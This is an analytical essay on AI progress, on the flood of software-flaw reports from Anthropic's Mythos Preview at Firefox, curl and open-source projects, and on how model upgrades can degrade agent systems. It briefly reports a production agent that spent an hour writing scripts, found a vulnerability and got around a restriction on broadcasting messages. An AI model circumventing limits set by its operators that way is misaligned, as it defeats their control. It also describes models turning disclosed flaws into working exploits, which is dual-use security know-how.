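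Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, have long disagreed about whether AI progress is continuous. Christiano expects that a model that does something important well will usually follow others that did it somewhat worse, while Yudkowsky expects sudden breaks from the trend. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum discussion, collects critics' responses to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ("FOOM" is slang for extremely fast self-improvement). One critic, the philosopher William MacAskill, considers sudden large leaps unlikely. He still thinks that AI might get from automating AI research to superintelligence, an ability far beyond that of any person, within months or years, which he contrasts with the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky once considered.

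The measurements of Mythos Preview support Christiano's view on the size of the steps. The lead was only months, and OpenAI had a model a few months behind. Leads on the general index have also shortened. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Yudkowsky's main argument, however, does not require a sudden jump in ability. He thinks developers have to solve alignment, which means making an AI's aims match what people intend, before an AI first becomes able to take control. Even if ability rose smoothly up to that point, the consequences of a mistake would change abruptly. Christiano agrees that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something from earlier experiments and failures. They disagree about whether the behaviour of weaker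 models helps predict how a model able to take control would behave.

One participant in the discussion compares this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose rubber seals had become too cold. A seal either holds back hot gas or fails to. Another participant replies that such examples show a sudden failure is possible, while the book's argument requires it to be almost certain. The simulated attack partly supports both sides, because the completed attacks appeared suddenly, but anyone who had watched Opus 4.6 get halfway through the network had some warning.

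### The trend from June to December 2026

If Mythos Preview had begun a faster trend, later models should have scored well above the old trend line. By early autumn they had not done so on Epoch AI's general index, where the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Mythos Preview has no score on that index. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5 when the trend line stood at 162.0. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 followed in July with 161.1 and 161.6. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5 and Fable 5 still had the highest score, so the record was about seven weeks behind the trend.

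GPT-6 Astra closed that gap in September. Lee gives its score as 166, and the line rose from 165.3 to 166.1 during that month. If Mythos Preview's lead had been the same on Epoch AI's index as on Anthropic's, the model would have scored about 165 in April. Public models reached that level five months later, which is consistent with a temporary lead and an unchanged underlying pace.

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as joint leaders in *The Epoch Brief*, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Fable 5.1 had scored 164 in Lee's comparison. Scores can evidently shift by about two points between updates, equivalent to nearly two months of progress, so a small distance from the trend line is weak evidence that a model is ahead or behind.

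Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a five-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but a single gain on a different index cannot be converted into months ahead of a trend. On Epoch AI's index, the trend line reaches 168.8 in early December, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record. A model 5.8 points above the line, as Mythos Preview was, would score 174.6, which is still inside that interval and so would not be enough to show that the trend had changed.

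Even the top models on the index are some way below the replacement threshold in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both leaders and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in cybersecurity, but the tests that showed it are becoming too easy to show differences between the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the new tests that had separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 only a few months earlier. A model twice as good at building attacks would also score 100%, so the test can't measure the difference.

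## Firefox, curl and the queue of unpatched software flaws

Tests could not show whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend at finding software flaws, but several organisations have published what happened when people began using it to find them. To repair a security flaw, someone has to find it and someone has to check that it is real. The software's maintainers then receive a report and write a fix, called a patch, which users have to install. In April 2026 a better model suddenly made finding flaws much easier, while most of the later work still depended on people.

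Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave about 50 organisations early access through its Project Glasswing programme to let them repair important software first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), after a month most of these partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than ten thousand. Anthropic also ran the model on more than a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

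### Firefox: a new model in an existing pipeline

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among the first to use the model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports 22 security fixes in Firefox 148 from a search with Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150, about twelve times as many, from a search with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 required unusual steps from the victim, and 11 were minor. A high-severity flaw alone is rarely enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs each website in an isolated process and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to escape it.

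The tooling changed as well as the model between the two searches. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Anthropic sent the first set of flaws in February, and that Mozilla then built its own scaffold. Its engineers started from their existing system for fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. When a model in the scaffold flags a possible flaw, it writes a test case and runs it, so most false alarms never reach an engineer. Mozilla's earlier experiments, with models such as GPT-4, had produced too many false alarms to be practical.

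The engineers tuned this scaffold with Opus 4.6, ran many copies in parallel on different files, and connected it to the systems that remove duplicates, assign bugs and ship fixes. When they got Mythos Preview, switching to it was "trivial". The finished pipeline was an overhang, like the courier tool that the kitchen-appliance shop had connected a year too early.

The twelvefold increase therefore overstates what the model contributed. Firefox's monthly security fixes had already risen from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March 2026, before reaching 423 in April. Mozilla gives no separate count for Opus 4.6 in the finished pipeline, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

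Still, a moderately better model could have produced much of it. Mozilla found that a new model is simultaneously better at spotting a possible flaw, building the test case that proves it, and explaining the problem to an engineer. If a model gets a flaw through each of these three stages 40% of the time, it delivers 6.4% of the flaws it looks at (0.4³). At 80% per stage, it delivers 51%, or eight times as many.

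Engineers still had to repair every flaw. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, about 14 a day. Mozilla describes long working days and tells other teams that they may have to reprioritise everything else. Mozilla could keep up because it had paid staff it could move from other work.

A few years before the new searches, outside researchers escaped Firefox's isolated processes by tampering with certain shared objects. Mozilla responded by locking those objects throughout the browser instead of fixing each case. The logs from the new searches contain many attempts to use the same method, and the lock stopped them.

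### curl: one minor flaw, then a flood

Mythos Preview found far less in curl, a data-transfer tool and code library that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes that someone with access to the model scanned about 178,000 lines of code for him and sent a report in early May listing five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity flaw. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was a bug with no effect on security. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real.

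Earlier AI tools had already scanned the same code. Over the previous eight to ten months, their findings had led to 200 to 300 fixes, including fixes for a dozen or more security flaws. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools, and called the excitement about it mostly marketing. However, a model can only find flaws that earlier tools left behind, so a short list of findings from well-searched code is weak evidence about how good the model is.

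The scan is also weak evidence that the code is clean. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) reports that by 26 May, less than three weeks after the scan, the curl project had twelve confirmed security flaws waiting for its next release. By November it had confirmed 81 flaws that year, compared with the 188 it had published in its whole history up to May. Most reports came from outside researchers using their own AI tools.

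Mozilla argues that the flaws in a program are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. If so, reports of new flaws should eventually stop. curl's record offers some support, since as of May 2026 its last confirmed flaw rated above medium severity dated from October 2023. But developers add new flaws when they change the code, and reports to curl were still increasing after a year of intensive searching.

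The work of checking reports changed most for curl. In 2025 the problem was reports of invented flaws, which the team called "slop". Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* that these had practically disappeared by spring 2026. The accurate reports that replaced them take more work, because the team can't responsibly ignore them. In May they arrived at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025. The team has to verify each claim, judge its severity and write a patch. For a real security flaw, it also has to work out which versions are affected and write a public advisory.

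### The arithmetic of the queue

If maintainers start with a backlog of *B* reports, receive *a* new ones a day and complete *c* a day, the backlog after *t* days is *B* + (*a* − *c*)*t*. It grows whenever *a* is larger than *c*, as the backlog of unapproved refunds did at the shop.

Anthropic's figures for open-source projects provide real numbers for the calculation. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the counts for 22 May, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives those for 2 November, 164 days later.

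| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about 3 patches a day, so the backlog of unpatched flaws grew by 18 a day, from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers would have needed nearly four years to clear the backlog at the same pace.

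Anthropic's May update gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but that average must leave out the thousands of flaws that were still open. In a steady queue, the number of items waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, so if all 21 reports a day took two weeks, only about 300 would be waiting at any time. The average probably covers only the serious flaws that maintainers had already dealt with.

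The growth looks less alarming per project. The reports covered 281 projects in May and 680 in November, so the average number of unpatched flaws per project rose from 5.3 to 6.6. Most of the increase came from new projects joining the queue. The share of reports that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, as one would expect when patches lag behind reports.

Unanswered reports are a clearer sign of strain. In May, maintainers had not responded to 145 reports, or 9% of the total. By November, they had not responded to 1,452, or 29%. Some of those reports had only just gone out, but many maintainers had apparently not managed even to reply, which takes far less time than writing a patch.

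### Problems with the counts

Anthropic almost certainly misses some patches, because maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the patch itself using Claude. Counting methods also differ. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at 217 instead of 629. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces both numbers to Anthropic. The larger number includes every reported flaw that has a patch, and the smaller only those marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and advertises its products at the end of its article.

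Many of the reports may not describe security flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check. A mistaken report never leads to a patch, so it can stay in the unpatched total indefinitely. By November, Anthropic had also marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Even if the unpatched total included all of those, removing them would leave about 2,400, still well above the May figure.

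The outside firms confirmed 94% of the possible flaws they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the total. Help Net Security, drawing on an analysis by the security company Echo, warns that the cases reviewed by 22 May were probably not a random sample.

The November counts combine Mythos Preview with other Claude models. They cover the whole search programme, so the increase after May cannot be attributed to a single model replacement.

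None of these problems is large enough to reverse the main result. The backlog would have stayed level only if maintainers had released about 21 patches a day and Anthropic had missed six of every seven.

### How the bottleneck moved

Maintainers were the bottleneck, patching 3 flaws a day, so a model that found 182 possible flaws a day instead of 91 would not increase the number of patches. It would only lengthen the review queue, which already held about 28,000 findings that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed and no maintainer had received.

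Anthropic regards human review as the step that limits its own reporting. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service that bypasses this step by sending the model's reports directly to projects that enrol. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. These projects get reports sooner, but their maintainers have to do the checking that security firms did before.

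curl signed up in late October. Early on 5 November, as recounted by Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project got an automated email with 45 claimed security flaws. He entered them into curl's public tracker over several days so that his colleagues would not have to face them all at once. The team accepted five as security flaws, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about. The model had found real problems in 41 of 45 cases, but most were unlikely to affect anyone, and eleven were still open when Stenberg wrote. He said that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

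Maintainers seem to fix a larger share of reported flaws when the findings are checked more thoroughly first. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that verifies each finding and attaches a reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% for Anthropic. However, he is describing his own service, which is small enough for careful checking to be practical. Checking 38,000 findings as carefully would again leave them waiting for reviewers.

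### Effects on suppliers and policies

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures because they needed time to design patches. curl went further and accepted no security reports between 1 July and 3 August, except from customers with paid support, according to ThreatCluster's *Curl Project Pauses Bug Reports Amid AI Submission Overload*. Such a pause gives maintainers a rest, but the flaws stay in the software, and researchers can send in their reports when it ends.

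The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches and that Microsoft expected its monthly releases to keep growing. A release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Customers have to test and install the patches in each release, so the extra findings created work for organisations that had never used the model.

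The increase also appeared in public records. Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations. The April count was 142% above the 2025 average, and the May count was 262% above it. The full increase is probably larger, because a flaw may enter the records long after someone finds it. The effect was much harder to see across all software. VulnCheck could attribute 442 recorded flaws to Anthropic by November, about 0.5% of the year's total. That count excludes any flaws that Glasswing partners found and patched in their own products without crediting Anthropic.

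The money went mainly to searching for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, while seven companies, including Anthropic, had together given $12.5 million in March to help maintainers check and repair flaws. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) welcomes those grants and argues that AI companies should do more to support the people who have to deal with the findings. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because models can also help write patches, but the credits did not go directly to checking and repair, where capacity was short.

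### The time before users install a patch

Attackers can skip most of the queue because they don't need an outside review, a report to the maintainer or a public advisory to exploit a flaw. A better model can therefore help them sooner than it helps the people who depend on patches.

Waiting is risky because people with similar tools tend to find the same flaws. etn.se's *New problem* reports that curl and HAProxy, a program that distributes traffic between servers, have received reports of the same flaw from different people several days in a row. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger also suggest this. VulnCheck counted two in early September and about 1,650 in November, though Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches and may have marked many of them at once. If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker finds a particular flaw, the chance that one has found it is 13% after two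 weeks and 60% after 90 days, the usual limit before researchers publish the details.

Users who have not installed a patch remain at risk after its release, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what has changed. The Atlantic Council describes tests in which Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Anthropic normally withholds details for about 45 days after a patch to give users time to install it, but its count of patches does not show how many users have done so.

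A better supply of reports has overloaded curl and lengthened this period for some flaws. Since 26 October the project, known for its caution, has disclosed flaws of low and medium severity before fixing them, in the hope that more people would help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time at the expense of curl's users, and says the team saw no way to avoid it.

So far, VulnCheck has found that attackers exploited 2 of the 442 published flaws it attributed to Anthropic. That is reassuring about these flaws, but the list leaves out most of those still waiting for a report or a patch.

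### Companies that repair their own code

Anthropic also sells a tool called Claude Security, which searches a company's code for flaws and can propose fixes. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic doesn't give the number of customers or the severity of the flaws, so comparing this rate directly with the 3 patches a day in open-source projects would exaggerate the difference in speed.

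Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, yet the process around it produced far more patches. Anthropic attributes this to these companies fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and a volunteer maintainer. Mozilla's experience suggests that open source itself is not the obstacle, since Firefox is open source too. The people who ran the search at Mozilla worked alongside the engineers who wrote the patches, and could adjust the search when those engineers got too many reports or the wrong kind.

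The same improvement in finding flaws can therefore lead to hundreds of repairs in one organisation and many unanswered emails in another. The spare capacity at the slowest stage of a process like this is a better guide to the next model's effect than the model's test scores.

### Better searching or more searching

Epoch AI doubts that the spike in recorded flaws shows a leap in ability, because spending on the search rose. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

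The partners' $100 million budget was big enough to find their first ten thousand serious flaws. Spending all of it would have allowed $10,000 per flaw, and Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars. Models were already good at finding flaws before April, as shown by curl's 200 to 300 fixes from earlier tools and the flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox. The security company AISLE reports that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

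Someone would have to test both models with the same scaffold, code and budget to settle the question. Until then, the 262% measures the combined effect of a new model, better scaffolds and a lot of money. Which of these filled the queue makes little difference to the maintainers. The causes are also hard to separate even in principle, because the announcement of a much better model persuaded many organisations to start searching for flaws.

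Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter. Fewer false alarms are valuable because human review is the bottleneck. The outside firms reviewed about 27 findings a day. If 94% are real, they confirm about 26 flaws a day, but if half are real, they confirm about 14 with the same effort. Cloudflare's team considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'.

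The model seems to be worse at judging severity. Help Net Security describes 27 published flaws for which the model's ratings could be compared with those of maintainers and independent scorers. The model rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating. In Temporal Server, a program for coordinating other software, the model gave its top rating to a flaw that an attacker could use only with a privileged internal credential. The maintainers scored that flaw 2.3 out of 10. Of the 27 ratings, 13 were too high and one was too low, so a maintainer who followed the model's order would have started with several flaws that could wait.

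## When a better model makes an agent worse

At curl, a better model did its job well but overloaded the people who had to deal with the results. A replacement model can also make a system perform worse without overloading anyone, because the other parts of the system have adapted to the old model, including its mistakes.

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers described the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They called it the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to correct the first one's outputs, and perhaps a third to correct the second's. Each correction is based on the previous model's errors, so improving the first model leaves the others correcting errors that no longer occur. This can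 cause an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single part more accurate makes the whole system worse. Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its owners, who then cannot test how a change will affect those teams' systems.

### Improvements that defeat themselves

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as one that improves a model but makes at least one later model in the system worse, even after engineers retrain the later model on the new outputs. Companies rarely retrain anything when they replace a language model, so they don't have even that protection.

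The researchers produced the effect in a vision system of the kind used in self-driving cars. One model estimated distances from a pair of cameras, and others used its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. Training the distance model with a different objective reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new distance model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most of the cars were relatively far away.

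One pedestrian detector's score fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better. The detector had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When the researchers removed those from the training data, the detector scored 30.53 with the old distance model and 34.20 with the new one, which was only about as good as its score before the upgrade.

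Errors can also cancel out. Suppose one program predicts deliveries two days too late, another predicts them two days too early, and a third uses the average. The average is right until someone fixes the first program, and then it is a day too early.

### A check that fits the old mistakes

Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop's old model gets 10% of refunds wrong, mostly by counting the delivery charge twice. The shop's check blocks any refund larger than the price of the item, which catches 90% of these errors, so 1% of refunds go out wrong. The new model gets only 4% wrong, but its typical mistake is to refund the wrong one in an order with several items. Those amounts look normal, so the check catches only half of the errors and 2% of refunds go out wrong.

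If a model errs on a share *e* of refunds and the check catches a share *c* of those errors, the share of refunds that are wrong and get through is *e*(1 − *c*). To do no worse than before, the shop would need a check that catches at least 75% of the new model's errors (1 − 0.01/0.04). The shop is also unlikely to notice the problem, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain, and the drop in blocked refunds from 90 to 20 per 1,000 looks like an improvement.

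A check that tests the result itself is more likely to keep working when a new model replaces the old one. For example, a Mozilla test case that triggers a flaw is good evidence of that flaw, whichever model wrote the test.

Some restrictions work only because the model gives up trying to get around them. In an interview with Lyu and colleagues, one agent builder described a production agent that was not allowed to broadcast messages. The agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. The incident may not have followed an upgrade, but the same restriction would have looked secure with a less persistent model.

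### Losses behind a better average

Model upgrades regularly worsen performance on some tasks, even when the average improves. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions, changing only the model name in their requests. They asked each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

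| Replacement | Test | Average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Expert knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Expert knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
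| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Chance does not explain these changes, because the same procedure almost never found a reliable change when the researchers shuffled the labels of the two models 1,000 times. However, they had chosen tests on which the models did neither almost perfectly nor very badly, so the shares would probably be smaller on easier work.

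Even if only a small share of tasks get worse, that matters to a company that uses an agent for many kinds of task. If the shop's agent handles 20 kinds of request and each has an independent 5% chance of getting worse, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

Agent developers interviewed by Lyu and colleagues saw whole systems improve or regress after a supplier's update, even though their own code, prompts and tools had not changed. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything". The developers also found it hard to tell a real regression from noise, and one could get different scores by running the same configuration twice. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open-weight models in which a single run missed 42% of the questions where performance had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those where it had not. Fifty runs per question would solve this, but few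 teams can afford that at every update.

If developers could predict which cases a new model would handle worse, they could keep using the old model for those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) evaluated possible warning signs, such as the new model's confidence, on six updates and six tests. The most useful sign varied by type of task, and combining several rarely worked better than using the best one.

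Going back to the old model can also lose correct results. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines systems in which a model judges whether search results are relevant. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements, while going back lost 21.8% of the new model's. The newer model therefore made about 19% more correct judgements (0.933/0.782). A company that reverses an upgrade because of a few visible failures may lose more than it regains.

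### How much of a jump belongs to the model

If the scaffold matters as much as the model, a jump after an upgrade may be weak evidence about the new model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which tests models in different scaffolds and records both accuracy and cost. They predicted scores from the cost and the choice of test, and found that adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In some cases, a different scaffold achieved the same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as web research, pairs of models kept the same order in both scaffolds only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

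These results overstate the scaffold's role in raw ability, because they measure performance for a given price and scaffolds differ enormously in price. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one test, so it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from a good scaffold or an easy test.

Bulut's *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) found the opposite balance in 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of 500 software repairs. Across all runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the combination of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so their effects could not be separated from the scaffold's. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped properly, the model's share was 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the combination's 5%. With so few runs, the model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%.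 On a second test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the corresponding shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) summarises a comparison of five models, five agent designs and six tests, in which the model also mattered more than the scaffold.

The model's share is large partly because the data covers a wide range of models. The SWE-bench runs date from 2023 to 2026 and solved between 0.4% and 79% of the tasks. The difference is much smaller when a company replaces one model with its successor.

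In that situation the scaffold stays the same, so its general quality cancels out. The change in performance then depends on the difference in ability between the two models and the difference in how well each suits this scaffold. Bulut's figures can be used to estimate how often poor fit would outweigh better ability. In the overlapping runs, the effect of the combination has a standard deviation of about 0.56 on the logarithmic scale of ability, so the difference between two such effects has a standard deviation of about 0.79 (0.56 × √2). Assuming the effects follow a normal distribution, a new model that is better by 0.5 on average, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 62%, would do worse than the old one in about 26% of scaffolds. That share would fall to about 10% if the new model were better by 1, enough to raise 50% to 73%, and to less than 1% if it were better by 2. These percentages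 are probably too high, because Bulut's combination effect also includes random variation between runs and changes in the scaffold's version.

Most of a large jump in an unchanged scaffold therefore comes from the model. A small gain or loss may mainly reflect how well the model suits the scaffold. For example, DeepSeek's upgrade added eight repairs in one of Liu and Han's scaffolds and none in the other.

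Model suppliers have an advantage when they also build the agent. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised these two coding agents for their own models. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that as models and scaffolds develop together, a new model could perform worse in other companies' scaffolds.

### Old workarounds

Fallbacks that builders wrote for a weaker model can make an agent a poor fit for a better one. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that "today's design pattern may be tomorrow's anti-pattern". Another expected context management and fast verification to remain useful, but thought superficial workarounds would become unnecessary. About 68% of the survey respondents considered it effective to keep the lasting parts of an agent separate from the workarounds when building it. These are self-reports,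 and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies.

A controlled comparison suggests that builders should not remove scaffolding just because a model is stronger. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more than Anthropic's smaller models from scaffolds that separate planning from action, although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend on the scaffold least. Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs that failed because of a software fault count as wrong answers. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain some of the gap. Starace had also switched off the models' own reasoning, which probably made a separate planning step more useful.

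### Upgrades that needed no rework

Many replacements go smoothly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a better model often improves the models after it too, and Mozilla found the switch to Mythos Preview trivial.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes a model replacement in a question-answering system at the software company Verint, which handles 5.3 million chats a month. The engineers had to replace Claude 3 Haiku and tested ten candidate set-ups, nearly all with the prompt they had written for the old model. Seven gave more correct answers on both sets of questions, by margins too large to attribute to chance. Claude 4.5 Haiku gained most, about 13 points on one set and 8 on the other. The engineers also tried adapting the prompt to another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, in several ways, but none was clearly better than the original prompt, which "generalizes surprisingly well".

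Switching this system to a new model was easy because each question arrives with its own source texts, and the model only has to write an answer from them. The engineers could also reject candidate models, including one that did worse than the old model, whereas a customer whose supplier changes the default model gets the new one even if it is worse.

### Formats and thresholds

Verint rejected two of OpenAI's open-weight models before measuring the quality of their answers, because they could not reliably produce the XML structure that the rest of the product required. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples to the prompt quickly fixed it.

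Format also explains one of the losses that Xu and Wu measured. Under strict scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 at following instructions. When the scoring program ignored superficial differences in formatting, the gap shrank to 0.04 points. A program that accepts only the exact format would therefore fail more often with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though a human reader might see no difference.

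Some experimental agents exchange internal numerical representations instead of text, which ties them closely to particular models. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sending model in a pair of small models that communicate this way. The receiving model had solved 12% of a set of mathematics problems with the original sender and 0.5% with no communication. With the new sender it solved 0.67%, so almost all the benefit was lost. Plain text works across different models much more easily, which helps explain why so many ordinary upgrades succeed.

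A threshold can stop working well without any visible error. Sculley and colleagues warn that if a model's scores have been consistently off, the systems that use them have probably adjusted to the error, so correcting the scores causes a sudden change. Suppose the shop sends a reply automatically when the model's confidence score is at least 95%. The old model was overconfident and reached this threshold on 700 of 1,000 messages. The new model is right more often and its confidence scores are more accurate, but it reaches the threshold on only 400, so employees have to answer 600 messages instead of 300.

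### Notes left by the old model

Stored data can keep an old model's weaknesses in the system after the model is replaced. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Ankit Goyal and Jaideep Ray wrote 48 artificial histories of an agent's past work, each with 160 questions. The answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from its training. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each condensed the histories into notes, then answered the questions from its own notes and from the other's.

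| Source of the answers | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen's notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| The full history | 71.2% | 91.0% |

If a company replaced Llama with Qwen, clearly the better model for this work, but kept the notes Llama had written, its agent's accuracy would fall from 37.6% to 33.9%. Accuracy would barely change if the company replaced Qwen with Llama and kept Qwen's notes. The notes mattered more than the model reading them, because in an earlier check Qwen's notes had preserved 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 65%.

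Facts that the old model left out of its notes are lost unless someone kept the original records. Rewriting the notes without those records never restored 90% of the accuracy the new model achieved with its own notes. With the records, Qwen restored that much for 34 of the 48 histories, at a typical cost of $0.76 each. Llama did so for none because it reached its output limit before finishing.

The format of the memory mattered a great deal. When both models filled in records with fixed fields, such as a project and its deadline, changing which model wrote the records changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. But Goyal and Ray had designed those fields for this task, and a real agent often needs to remember things that nobody planned a field for.

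Many agents use a separate model to search their memory by meaning. In a test of upgrading that model, converting the whole memory to the new version raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while converting half of it raised accuracy by only 5. The software gave no error when the memory was half converted because the old and new entries were the same size.

The study covers only one pair of models and uses scripted histories, so the size of the losses will differ in other systems. The risk should be greatest for an agent that has written its own notes for months and discarded the original records.

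### Habits of trust

People adapt to a model too. They learn which of its answers to check, and that knowledge may be wrong for the model that replaces it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on how people who operate a machine-learning system can perform worse after it improves.

Some of the developers Lyu and colleagues interviewed knowingly accept code they do not yet understand as long as it runs. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started giving up on reading them. A team with this habit may accept the next model's code in the same way before anyone knows what kinds of mistakes that model makes.

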